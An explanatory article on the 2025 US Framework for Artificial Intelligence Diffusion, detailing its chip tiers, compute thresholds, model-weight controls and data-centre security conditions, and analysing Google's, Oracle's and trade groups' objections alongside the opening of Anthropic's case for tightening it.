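# Google's objections to the 2025 US rule on exports of AI chips and models

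## What the January 2025 rule would have required

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, was a US regulation on exports of advanced AI chips and the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule would have capped the number of AI chips that most countries could buy and limited where American cloud companies could build data centres. It would also have put the contents of some trained AI models under export control for the first time. The deadline for both compliance and public comment was 15 May 2025. BIS never enforced the rule, and days before the deadline it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to apply it, according to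 the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

While the rule was still due to take effect, Google and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disagreed about it. Google told the government in March 2025 that the rule put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies. Anthropic asked the government to keep the rule and tighten some of its limits. Much of their disagreement depends on details of the rule's text and on what the government hoped it would achieve.

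### Export licences and the earlier chip controls

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most American goods don't need one. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each under a code (such as 3A090 for advanced chips), and its regulations specify which items need a licence for which countries. The regulations cover the first shipment out of the United States, any later shipment from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. This is important for AI chips because Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones.

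When a company applies for a licence, officials follow a published policy for that kind of case. The applicant can expect a licence under a "presumption of approval", unless officials find a problem, and a refusal under a "presumption of denial". A "licence exception" lets a company ship without applying if it meets stated conditions.

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022 by requiring licences to export them, and the machines for making them, to China. It wanted to keep foreign military and intelligence services from building advanced AI of their own. It expected them to use AI for faster and more accurate military planning, autonomous systems in radar, jamming and electronic warfare, weapons design, and mass surveillance of citizens. In 2023 it extended the controls to more countries, and to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed state, wherever they were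 buying. In 2024 it opened a simpler route for vetted data centres and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.

Those measures covered chips going to countries and companies that the US government distrusted, where even a small number seemed dangerous. The diffusion rule covered large numbers of chips going everywhere else.

### The government's reasons

BIS justified the rule by the harm a capable model could do in the wrong hands. Citing a 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, it feared that AI would serve foreign armies and spy agencies, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. In its most concrete example, a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and troubleshooting advice, allowing people without the usual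 expertise to design and produce a weapon at low cost. The Department of Homeland Security had reached a similar view in April 2024 about both states and non-state groups. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), countries of concern were already using AI, some of it American, for cyber operations and human rights abuses.

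One way barred users could get controlled chips is diversion, in which someone passes a legally exported chip on to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have it. BIS pointed to public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no controls applied.

BIS worried still more about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and a thief can instantly send copies anywhere in the world. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that developers build in to make a model refuse dangerous requests. BIS reasoned that a terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights could keep the model's full capabilities permanently, so the damage from a single leak might be irreversible.

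The rule also had a commercial aim. The White House wanted to ensure "that the world's AI runs on American rails". BIS accepted that American developers might need large clusters of chips abroad to keep their lead, and that foreign companies might find good uses for AI that American ones would miss. It decided that the largest clusters and the newest model weights should reach most of the world later than the United States and its close allies, which would give the government and the developers time to study each generation of models and work on safeguards.

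BIS based its central claim, that the next generation of models would make these dangers much worse, on agreement among unnamed technical experts in government and gave no test results for any model. It also did not estimate what the rule would cost cloud companies, though its paperwork statement estimated 800 additional filings. Export rules are exempt from the usual American requirement to publish a draft first, so BIS issued this one as an "interim final rule", which took effect on 13 January and was open to comment afterwards. The docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) lists 67 comments.

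### How the rule counted chips

All the limits on quantity used one measure, total processing performance (TPP). For each processing unit on a chip, the formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

and the chip's score is the sum over its units. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Such a step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and a neural network consists largely of steps like this. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 300 × 16, or 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Where a chip gets different scores at different bit lengths, the highest counts.

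The worldwide control covered chips with a score of 4,800 or more, and chips scoring 1,600 or more if their performance was high for their silicon area. Powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, could still be exported to most countries under a separate exception. The definition covered graphics processors, which Nvidia sells, and also named tensor processing units, the kind of AI chip that Google designs.

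An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick for AI computing power, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplied by 16, that gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Dividing any limit in the rule by this score turns it into H100-equivalents. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked this out as 49,901 H100-equivalents for the cap on each country and 1,699 for the small-order exemption, figures that the market research firm TrendForce reported. Both imply about 15,830 TPP per chip. BIS probably began with round numbers of H100s and multiplied, because its limits come out so close to round numbers when converted back:

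| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Cap on a Tier 2 country, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same cap after government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
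| National validated end user, per country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send controlled chips to any country, including allies, but eased that requirement more for some countries than for others. BIS did not give its three groups of countries short names, but lawyers and reporters soon called them Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, as in the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

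Tier 1 was the United States and 18 close partners: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. Buyers there could get chips without a licence or a quantity limit, but they had to sign a certificate. It committed them not to pass the chips to a company from outside Tier 1, and not to rent them to such a company to train a model advanced enough to fall under the new control on weights. Only buyers whose total reached 253 million TPP, roughly 16,000 H100s, had to submit the certificate to BIS.

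Tier 3 consisted of Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The formal policy was a presumption of denial. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* described the tier as "banned altogether", which is close to the practical effect for data-centre chips. The diffusion rule did not change the existing treatment of these countries.

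All other countries were in Tier 2, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. The rule split the European Union, putting ten member states in Tier 1 and the other 17, including Poland and Austria, in Tier 2.

The limits depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated. An Indian firm with a data centre in Germany could not use the Tier 1 exception, and a Chinese firm fell under the Tier 3 policy wherever it operated. Without the headquarters test, a buyer could have avoided its own country's limits by opening a subsidiary in a country with looser ones, as BIS believed some Chinese companies had done.

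### Small orders and country caps

Most of the new provisions concerned Tier 2. A buyer there could take up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS thought this far too little to train a leading model. The buyer had to certify that its total purchases from all suppliers were within the yearly limit, and the seller had to pass the certificate on to BIS. Sellers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, around 200 H100s. The exemption covered direct sales only, so a distributor could not use it to build up a stock for resale. Chips sold under the exemption did not count towards the country's cap.

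Larger orders needed a licence and were subject to a cap. Each Tier 2 country could receive a total of 790 million TPP in licensed chips from 2025 through 2027. Officials would presume approval up to that total and refuse applications beyond it. The count started in January 2025, so it excluded chips already in the country, and chips that later broke or left the country were subtracted. Applicants had to attach a firm purchase order, which made it harder to reserve a share of the cap on speculation. A government that gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips could have its country's cap raised by up to 100%.

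Every Tier 2 country had the same cap, so India and Malta were each limited to 50,000 H100-equivalents. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* called the whole arrangement an "unprecedented global export control regime". The uniform cap was part of what was new, since Swiss and Indian buyers of AI chips had previously faced no national total. According to TrendForce, CSIS also noted that the caps could shrink in effect as hardware improved. A limit fixed in TPP allows fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful, while the leading developers' clusters keep growing. BIS planned to review the allocations every year but set no figures beyond 2027.

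### Validated end users

A company with bigger plans could ask BIS to approve it in advance as a "validated end user". It could then import chips for its data centres without applying for a licence each time. BIS explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that these chips did not count against the host country's cap. Chips bought under licence by companies without this status used up part of the cap. The status had a national and a universal form.

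The national form was open to companies from anywhere outside Tier 3 and covered one country at a time. A holder's allocation in that country rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these figures to stay about twelve months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several companies could hold the status in one country, each with a full allocation, so a Tier 2 country with a few approved companies could have ended up with many times its nominal cap.

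To be approved, an applicant had to list its current and potential customers and show that it could prove the chips were still in the authorised country, for example by timing signals between them and secure servers nearby. If the applicant was from a Tier 2 country, its government also had to have an arrangement with the United States.

The universal form mattered most to Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Only companies with headquarters in Tier 1 could hold it. A single approval let them build data centres in any country outside Tier 3, with 180 days' notice to BIS before chips went to a new site. In exchange they had to keep the geographical spread of their computing power within fixed shares, which the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote into its conditions for validated end users as three ceilings:

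- no more than 25% of the company's total AI computing power outside Tier 1;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1;
- for companies with headquarters in the United States, no more than 50% outside the United States.

The total included every controlled chip owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. An American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed at most 250,000 outside Tier 1, with no more than 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country. To use the full 25% allowed outside Tier 1, it would have had to spread those chips over at least four Tier 2 countries.

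Because the ceilings were percentages, the number of chips they allowed grew with the company's total. A firm at its 25% limit could add one chip in Brazil or India for every three it added in Tier 1. The 7% ceiling was likely to be tighter for a company that wanted a single very large site, for instance in the Gulf. The third ceiling applied only to American companies, so a Japanese or French competitor with the same status did not have to keep half of its computing power at home.

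### The control on model weights

The rule added model weights to the control list under a new code, 4E091, because limits on chips do little to stop someone who steals a finished model. It covered the weights of any closed-weight model, meaning one whose developer does not publish them, if training had taken 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. BIS used computation as a stand-in for a model's capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It did not control models below the threshold because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

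The rule set out how to count the operations used in training. In a simple network with N weights, running one piece of training data forwards through the model takes 2N operations, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. By this formula, a model with one trillion weights reaches the 10²⁶ threshold after about 17 trillion pieces of data, which for a language model are words or parts of words. The total included later rounds of training and, in some cases, the computation behind an unpublished model that had generated much of the training data. Otherwise, a developer could have stayed under the threshold by moving part of the work into a second model.

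Running at 40% of peak speed, 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years to perform the threshold's 10²⁶ operations, so the small-order exemption was a minor risk by this measure. A country's whole cap of 50,000, gathered in one cluster, could have trained a model at the threshold in about two months. BIS was counting on frontier models having advanced further by the time anyone did this, and on the cap being divided among many buyers.

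The rule did not control published weights. BIS knew of no open model that had reached 10²⁶ operations. It also judged that open models did more good than harm for the time being, because small research groups used them to study safety and small companies used them to build products such as translation tools. Developers could also train a published model further without falling under the control, using up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations or a quarter of the current threshold, whichever was higher.

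That threshold could rise whenever someone released a stronger open model, including Chinese developers, over whose releases BIS had no say. A closed model was exempt if it had been trained with less computation than the best published methods would need to match the most capable open model on a range of common benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when an equal or better one was free to download. A developer unsure whether its model was exempt could rely on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to classify the model.

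By default, officials would deny licences to export model weights above the threshold to any recipient headquartered outside Tier 1. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could receive these weights without a licence, even at sites in Tier 2, if the site met certain security conditions. The rule also applied to weights that foreign developers produced abroad, if they had trained the model on chips subject to American controls.

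The controls on models covered where the weights were stored and who held them, but not the use of a model over the internet. A customer in Kenya or Vietnam could still send questions to a model in an American data centre, and validated end users could rent out chips for running models, rather than training them. Validated end users needed permission from BIS to train a model above the threshold outside Tier 1, or on behalf of a company from outside Tier 1. They could adapt an existing model for such a company if the extra training took no more than a quarter of the original computation.

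### Security conditions for data centres

Besides capping chip exports, the rule set unusually detailed security conditions to prevent the theft of model weights. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's security programme for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or a perimeter alarm system with a response time of 15 minutes.

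Operators had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation shared, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection that gave access to them. If the limit was high enough for someone to copy out the weights within six months, the connection had to run through a narrow interface that the operator had thoroughly reviewed for this kind of theft. For example, one trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which could be copied out in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second, many times slower than an ordinary home internet line.

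Operators also had to vet everyone with unescorted access, exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a Tier 3 country, and run a programme against insider threats. Tier 1 companies had to meet these conditions on buildings, software and staff to keep controlled weights in Tier 2 countries. BIS gave operators an extra eight months to comply, until 15 January 2026.

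The rule also required validated end users to be free of ties to the military and intelligence services of Tier 3 countries, remove Chinese-made AI chips and certain network equipment from their supply chains, protect chips in transit, and dispose of old ones in a way that BIS could verify. Twice a year they had to report how many controlled chips they had and where. A company that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or everywhere, and with it the right to build abroad without a licence for each shipment.

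## Google's case that the rule overburdened American cloud companies

Google made its public case against the diffusion rule in about 200 words of its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), a twelve-page submission dated 13 March. The Trump administration had asked the public for suggestions as it prepared an "AI Action Plan", a programme for keeping the United States ahead in AI. Google's suggestions covered many subjects, including power lines and patents, and export controls were the second of four topics in a chapter on investment.

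### The complaint

Google accepted export controls in principle. It wrote that they could "play an important role" in national security, but only if the government aimed them at the most relevant risks and left American businesses legitimate access to foreign markets. It also supported "the national security goals at stake" in the diffusion rule, but objected to the means.

Google's main objection was that export rules from the Biden years, including the diffusion rule, might undermine the new administration's economic goals "by imposing disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". These are companies that rent out computing power in their data centres, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. By "disproportionate", Google could have meant that the burden on American cloud companies was greater than the burden on their foreign competitors, or greater than the gain in security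 justified. Its warning about "undue competitive disadvantages for U.S. companies" supports the first reading, while its demand that controls target "the most pertinent risks" fits the second. Supporting the first claim would require a comparison with foreign cloud companies under the same rule, while supporting the second would require an estimate of the rule's burdens and security benefits.

Google added that the effects "may be counterproductive" but did not explain how. It may have been thinking of other critics' argument that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

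Google's wording was cautious throughout, and it did not ask the government to withdraw the rule. In the *Fortune* article *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, Meyer (2025) compared the large AI companies' proposals and concluded that Google "doesn't like the AI diffusion rule at all", a stronger statement than anything Google wrote.

The passage also leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it. Google named none of the rule's provisions, such as the caps on countries, the limits on where a validated company could keep its chips, or the security conditions for data centres. It gave no figures for costs, lost sales or cancelled projects. It did not mention the control on model weights, although it trains closed-weight models itself. In a later chapter, Google asked the Commerce Department to help develop security protocols for the most capable models,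 but it did not connect that request to the rule.

### The requests

Most of Google's requests concerned BIS, which would have had to enforce the rule. Google wanted the government to modernise BIS and give it adequate resources. It also wanted BIS to use AI tools to monitor supply chains and catch smugglers, and to process export licences faster. Beyond BIS, Google asked the government to work closely with other governments so that controls would be effective outside the United States, and to build energy supply and infrastructure at home.

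Google also asked for "consideration of wider ecosystem issues beyond limits on hardware exports". It did not say which issues it meant, and the phrase could cover software, cloud services, technical standards or the promotion of American products abroad. Google was a little more specific in the blog post announcing the submission, where it asked for export controls that would let America "export and provide AI services in foreign markets". Cloud companies earn their money from such services and often provide them from data centres near the customer.

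These requests are compatible with keeping the diffusion rule. Better funding and better tools against smuggling would help BIS enforce any set of controls. Of the requested changes, only faster licensing would have directly reduced the work of a cloud company that wanted to build abroad. The rule already had one remedy for slow licensing, since a universal validated end user needed a single approval instead of a licence for each shipment.

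Two trade groups shared Google's concern about the agency. TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a week later to make sure that BIS had proper resources. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, doubted that BIS could implement the rule while the federal government was cutting staff.

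### The promised analysis

Google said it would submit a more detailed analysis by 15 May 2025, the deadline for comments. No such analysis has been found. Google may have sent one of the 67 comments in the Bureau of Industry and Security's docket (BIS-2025-0001) in mid-May, but the Federal Register's summary of the docket does not name the commenters.

Several other organisations published their comments on the rule. The chip association's is dated 15 April, and Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) followed on 29 April. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* is also in the docket. Google may have dropped its comment because BIS announced days before the deadline that it would rescind the rule.

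The detailed arguments about burden therefore come from Oracle, Microsoft and the trade groups. Google may agree with some of these arguments, but it has not publicly adopted them.

### Where an American company could have put its chips

The rule's conditions for universal validated end users were written for companies like Google. An American company with this status could place up to 50% of its AI computing power abroad, up to 25% outside Tier 1 countries, and up to 7% in any single country outside Tier 1. The effect of these limits depends on the company's size. The totals used here are round numbers in H100-equivalents, not estimates for any real company.

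| Company's total | Minimum in the United States | Maximum outside Tier 1 | Maximum in one Tier 2 country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 7,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 70,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 1,250,000 | 350,000 |

Whether these limits burden a company depends on where its chips are and where it wants to add more. Suppose the company with one million chips has 700,000 in the United States, 200,000 in Europe and Japan, and 100,000 spread over five Tier 2 countries. It is well within every limit and could keep building in the same proportions indefinitely. Google's submission did not break down its own chips by country, so readers can't tell from it whether the limits would have changed any of Google's plans.

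A company that wanted one very large foreign site would have reached the 7% limit first. To put 100,000 H100-equivalents in India, it would have needed about 1.43 million worldwide. If it started with one million, none of them in India, it would also have had to add about 330,000 in other countries. At the limit, each further chip in India would have required about 13 more elsewhere. The company could instead have applied for national validated status, which allowed up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in a single country by 2027, but it would have needed a separate approval for each country where it used that status.

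The 50% requirement tied a company's growth abroad to its growth at home. A company that had reached its limits might have one million H100-equivalents, with 500,000 in the United States, 250,000 in allied countries and 250,000 in Tier 2. If an electricity shortage kept it from adding more than 100,000 at home in the next year, it could add only 100,000 abroad, including up to 50,000 in Tier 2, even if it had the customers, land and power to add more.

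Google called a potential lack of new energy supply "the core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term, in the same chapter as its passage on export controls. It cited a projection that the power demand of AI data centres would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026, and it considered American energy infrastructure and permitting inadequate for this growth. Google did not connect the potential shortage with the rule's limits on foreign sites. The Semiconductor Industry Association came closer to doing so. It complained that the rule limited how much American holders could add abroad and did nothing to help them build more at home. Google's point about energy and the association's point about building at home together support Google's complaint better than its own passage on export controls does.

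The association also objected that "more than twenty" NATO members were in Tier 2, although the number on the rule's list of countries is 19. A cloud company's data centres in Poland or Portugal therefore counted towards the same 25% allowance as those in Saudi Arabia. A company with many European customers could have used up much of that allowance in countries where the American government had never publicly described a danger.

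Still, the limits left a large company a great deal of room. At 40% of peak speed, 70,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold for a controlled model, in about six weeks. A site of that size could also run many ordinary business applications. Unlike the fixed caps on countries, the percentage limits did not become tighter as chips improved. Some of the chip association's members had nearly quadrupled the computing power of their products in two years.

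If the rule burdened American cloud companies disproportionately, it probably burdened the smaller ones more than Google. A company with universal status and a total of 100,000 AI chips could have placed only 7,000 of them in any single Tier 2 country, but it would have had to go through the same approval process and meet the same security standard as a company fifty times its size.

### Certification and existing data centres

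Oracle, another American cloud company, complained about the security conditions rather than the percentages. Glueck (2025), an executive vice-president at Oracle, gave the company's view in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, a post dated 5 January 2025. The rule was published ten days later, so the post deals with a draft.

Glueck objected mainly to the FedRAMP High standard, which the government created to protect its own most sensitive unclassified data. Glueck wrote that thousands of commercial data centres, including the overwhelming majority of those in the United States, did not meet the standard and had no reason to. Oracle had been through the process and did not recommend it to "the faint of heart". Glueck thought applying the standard worldwide would "fundamentally change the economics" of building data centres.

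The danger of stolen weights is a good reason to protect a site that stores an advanced model, but a much weaker reason to protect one where banks look for fraud or shops predict their sales. Glueck argued that most AI chips in commercial clouds are used for this second kind of work. However, a site's use can change, since its operator can load a different model onto the same machines in an afternoon. BIS would have had to trust the operator's account of what each site held, or inspect the sites.

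In its submission's chapter on selling to the government, Google called the existing system of accreditation and procurement a "labyrinth" and asked for faster, more automated FedRAMP approvals. It did not mention the diffusion rule there, but a company that finds FedRAMP approval too slow for its government business is unlikely to have welcomed it as a condition for building in Brazil.

The diffusion rule also posed a problem for older data centres. Cloud companies had spent some twenty years building them around the world, at sites chosen for their power and network connections, and had made commitments to customers there. Glueck asked how the rule would affect "sovereign clouds", which companies run inside a country under that country's own requirements, and banks that install a cloud company's equipment in their own buildings. He also asked about national health systems and data centres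 that a cloud company shares with another operator. Such customers often cannot move their work to a data centre in Virginia, even though the rule would have let them use American models over the internet.

Glueck was also concerned about replacing old chips. The published rule subtracted broken chips from a country's total, but the chip association complained that a company might need a licence to replace a failed chip, and that the caps did not allow for this. Replacements are usually more powerful, so a company with universal status that modernised its foreign sites before its American ones could have exceeded a percentage limit without adding any machines.

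Some of Oracle's objections did not apply to the rule as published. Glueck expected the rule to take effect 60 days after it appeared, which he said would turn the American cloud industry "upside down". BIS gave companies 120 days to comply, and until January 2026 to meet the security conditions. Glueck also said the exemption for small orders was close to worthless because all sellers to a country would share one total. The published rule gave each buyer its own yearly allowance, which did not count toward the country's cap.

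TechNet was more worried about paperwork. It told Lutnick that exporters would have to add up sales data from around the world, including their foreign competitors' sales, and that untested licensing requirements could disrupt companies' expansion plans. The rule required buyers to do part of this work by certifying their own purchases from all suppliers. TechNet also wanted to keep parts of the rule. It listed as "positive aspects" the exemption for allied countries, the greater flexibility on small purchases and the decision to set controls by country rather than by use.

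Neither these critics nor BIS estimated what compliance would cost a cloud company. Glueck claimed that the rule would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80%, but gave no calculation, and the figure concerned chip sales. The claim that the burden was too large for the security the rule provided therefore remains an opinion, as does the government's view that the burden was acceptable.

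### The advantage over foreign cloud companies

According to Oracle's Glueck, supporters of the rule answered complaints about its burden by arguing inside the government that it would protect the largest American cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, from foreign competition. Glueck thought this absurd and answered that the companies "don't need a ride".

The rule's text provides considerable evidence for the supporters' view. Suppose an American and an Indian company both want to offer AI computing in India. If the American company has universal status and one million H100-equivalents, it can place 70,000 of them in India without any counting towards India's cap. That is more than the 50,000 that all buyers in India without validated status could together import under licence by the end of 2027. The Indian company can buy about 1,700 a year without a licence and compete with other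 applicants for part of the 50,000. To get more, it needs national validated status, which also depends on an arrangement between the Indian and American governments. Until the two governments agree, many Indian customers who need a lot of computing power will have to rent it from a company based in the United States or an allied country.

National status could have reversed the advantage. An Indian company with that status could have had about 320,000 H100-equivalents in India in 2027. An American company with universal status would have needed nearly 4.6 million worldwide to have as many there. A few well-connected companies in India or the Gulf might have won approval and outbuilt Google in their home markets. But they would have had to apply to BIS separately for each country, because national status covered only one at a time.

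Companies from allied countries could also hold universal status under the same 25% and 7% limits, but the 50% requirement applied only to American companies. A French company with one million H100-equivalents could have kept all of them in allied countries outside the United States, or 750,000 if it used its full Tier 2 allowance. An American company of the same size could have kept at most 500,000 there, or 250,000 if it used its full Tier 2 allowance. This is the clearest case of the rule treating an American cloud company worse than a foreign one, but it would have mattered only to an American company that wanted more than half of its computing power abroad.

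These limits did not apply to Chinese cloud companies using Chinese chips, and the Semiconductor Industry Association pointed to Alibaba's and Huawei's expansion in emerging markets. The amount of business Chinese cloud companies could have taken depends on how many chips China could make.

The same association believed that universal status would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies, at the expense of smaller American ones. It also warned that a single hyperscaler could use up a country's entire cap, and that companies might apply early for more chips than they needed to block competitors. A hyperscaler with validated status would not have needed to draw on the cap, which reduced the danger, but the problem could still have arisen while the largest companies were waiting for approval. In both cases the association expected the big cloud companies to benefit, which does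 not fit well with Google's description of them as the rule's main victims.

Meyer reported that Microsoft wanted more countries in Tier 1, which would have relaxed the limits on its own construction. But Microsoft also asked for more resources to enforce a central requirement of the system, that advanced chips go to data centres the government had certified as secure. Microsoft said this would stop Chinese companies from renting powerful chips from small data centre operators in Asia and the Middle East that ask few questions about their customers. Those operators also compete with Microsoft. Google has a similar cloud business but spoke only of the system's burdens.

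Google's claim is weak if it means that American cloud companies would have fared worse than their rivals. They would have had a large advantage over most companies from Tier 2 and almost the same terms as those from allied countries. Google could more easily defend the narrower claim that the rule would have made some foreign projects slower, more expensive or impossible compared with no rule at all, though this effect would have varied by country. A single approval would have simplified exports to countries where earlier controls already required a licence for each shipment, but the restrictions would have been new in countries such as India and Switzerland, where buyers had faced no national limit.

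### Google's chips and its cloud

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have their own AI chips, according to a photo caption in Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*. The rule applied even to companies that designed their own chips, and it covered Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). If Google moved its own TPUs from the United States to its own data centre in Brazil, that counted as an export, even though Google sold nothing.

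This gave Google different interests from Nvidia, which sells chips to customers around the world. A cap on India's chip imports reduces the number Nvidia can sell there, but it also limits the chips available to Indian cloud companies, and some of their customers may then rent from Google. However, Google earns money from the chips it puts in its own data centres only when somebody uses them, so limiting where it may build also limits the market for its chips. Google complained about the effects on American cloud companies but did not mention that restrictions on their foreign competitors might benefit them.

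Making its own chips could also have made the percentage limits easier for Google to meet. The more TPUs it installed at home, the more computing power it could place abroad, and it depended less than other cloud companies on getting enough chips from Nvidia. It would still have needed factories to make the TPUs and electricity to run them. The chip association argued that if any stage of production took place in a Tier 2 country, the government could use the diffusion rule and a related rule on chip factories to count the same unfinished chips again in each country they passed through. In its hypothetical example, chips with 0.9 million units of computing power added 2.7 million to the countries' totals.

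The control on model weights may have mattered more to Google than to a company that only rents out machines, because Google develops the Gemini models and offers AI services through its cloud. To run a model above the threshold from a data centre in a Tier 2 country, Google had to store the weights there and meet the security conditions. It could instead have served those customers over the internet from an allied country, but with longer delays and no promise that their data would stay in their own country. This would have been a concrete burden on an American cloud company, but Google's passage doesn't mention it, perhaps because the company was saving such details for the longer analysis.

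### Google's later positions

After March 2025 Google said little in public about chip exports. Later that year Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to certify that they had met American demand before getting licences to sell advanced AI chips to countries of concern, such as China. The bill would have given large American cloud companies priority for Nvidia's chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic supported it and Nvidia opposed it. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* reported that Google took no public position, and The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reported that it had not commented. Amazon and Microsoft also make their own AI chips, so Google's TPUs may not explain why it didn't support the bill.

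Google commented in July 2026 on a related matter, the sale of access to its models. The *Financial Times* had found that Google and OpenAI were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon had accused all three Chinese companies of ties to China's military. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explained that the sales broke no American law because the controls applied to particular companies and places, and Singapore was not restricted. The diffusion rule would not have stopped the sales either, because it did not control the use of a model over the internet.

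*Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries* (Combs, 2026) quoted Google's defense that the sales had "strong protections". According to *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Financial Times* report, Google said its terms of use in Hong Kong and Singapore forbade distillation, the practice of training a competing model on another model's answers. Google also said restrictions by geography alone were not enough because users could easily get around them. BIS had reached much the same conclusion about chips when it included a headquarters test in the diffusion rule. Anthropic applied a similar test to its own models by barring Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, though it admitted the ban was hard to enforce.

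In November 2026 the government formally repealed the diffusion rule and introduced a narrower one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies headquartered in the United States from its new licence requirement for five countries, provided exporters report the shipments. American cloud companies thus avoided the kind of burden Google had complained about twenty months earlier. Google does not appear to have commented publicly on the repeal or the new rule.

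## Anthropic's case for keeping and tightening the rule

Of the four companies whose March 2025 proposals Meyer compared, only Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the number of chips that Tier 2 countries could import. It sent its full case to the Commerce Department on 29 April, sixteen days before the compliance deadline, asking the government to keep the diffusion rule, start enforcing it on time and strengthen it. Anthropic presented the rule, which the Biden administration had written, as building on the chip controls of Trump's first term.

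In an essay from early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued for stronger controls on chips for China. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the essay.

### Why chips, and why now

Anthropic based its argument on a forecast that it expected "powerful AI" as early as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match or surpass Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does, work alone on complex tasks for days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment and robots. Elsewhere in the comment, it wrote that such capabilities could be 18 to 36 months away, or between October 2026 and April 2028.

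The second step is that capability depends on computing power. Anthropic relied on "scaling laws", the observation that a model's performance improves predictably as developers increase its size, training data and training computation. To show that a shortage of chips was holding China back, it quoted the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, who called the American embargo the company's main constraint. It also cited the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training computation fivefold each year and Chinese developers threefold. If both sides started level, the Americans would have 4.6 times as much after three years at those rates.

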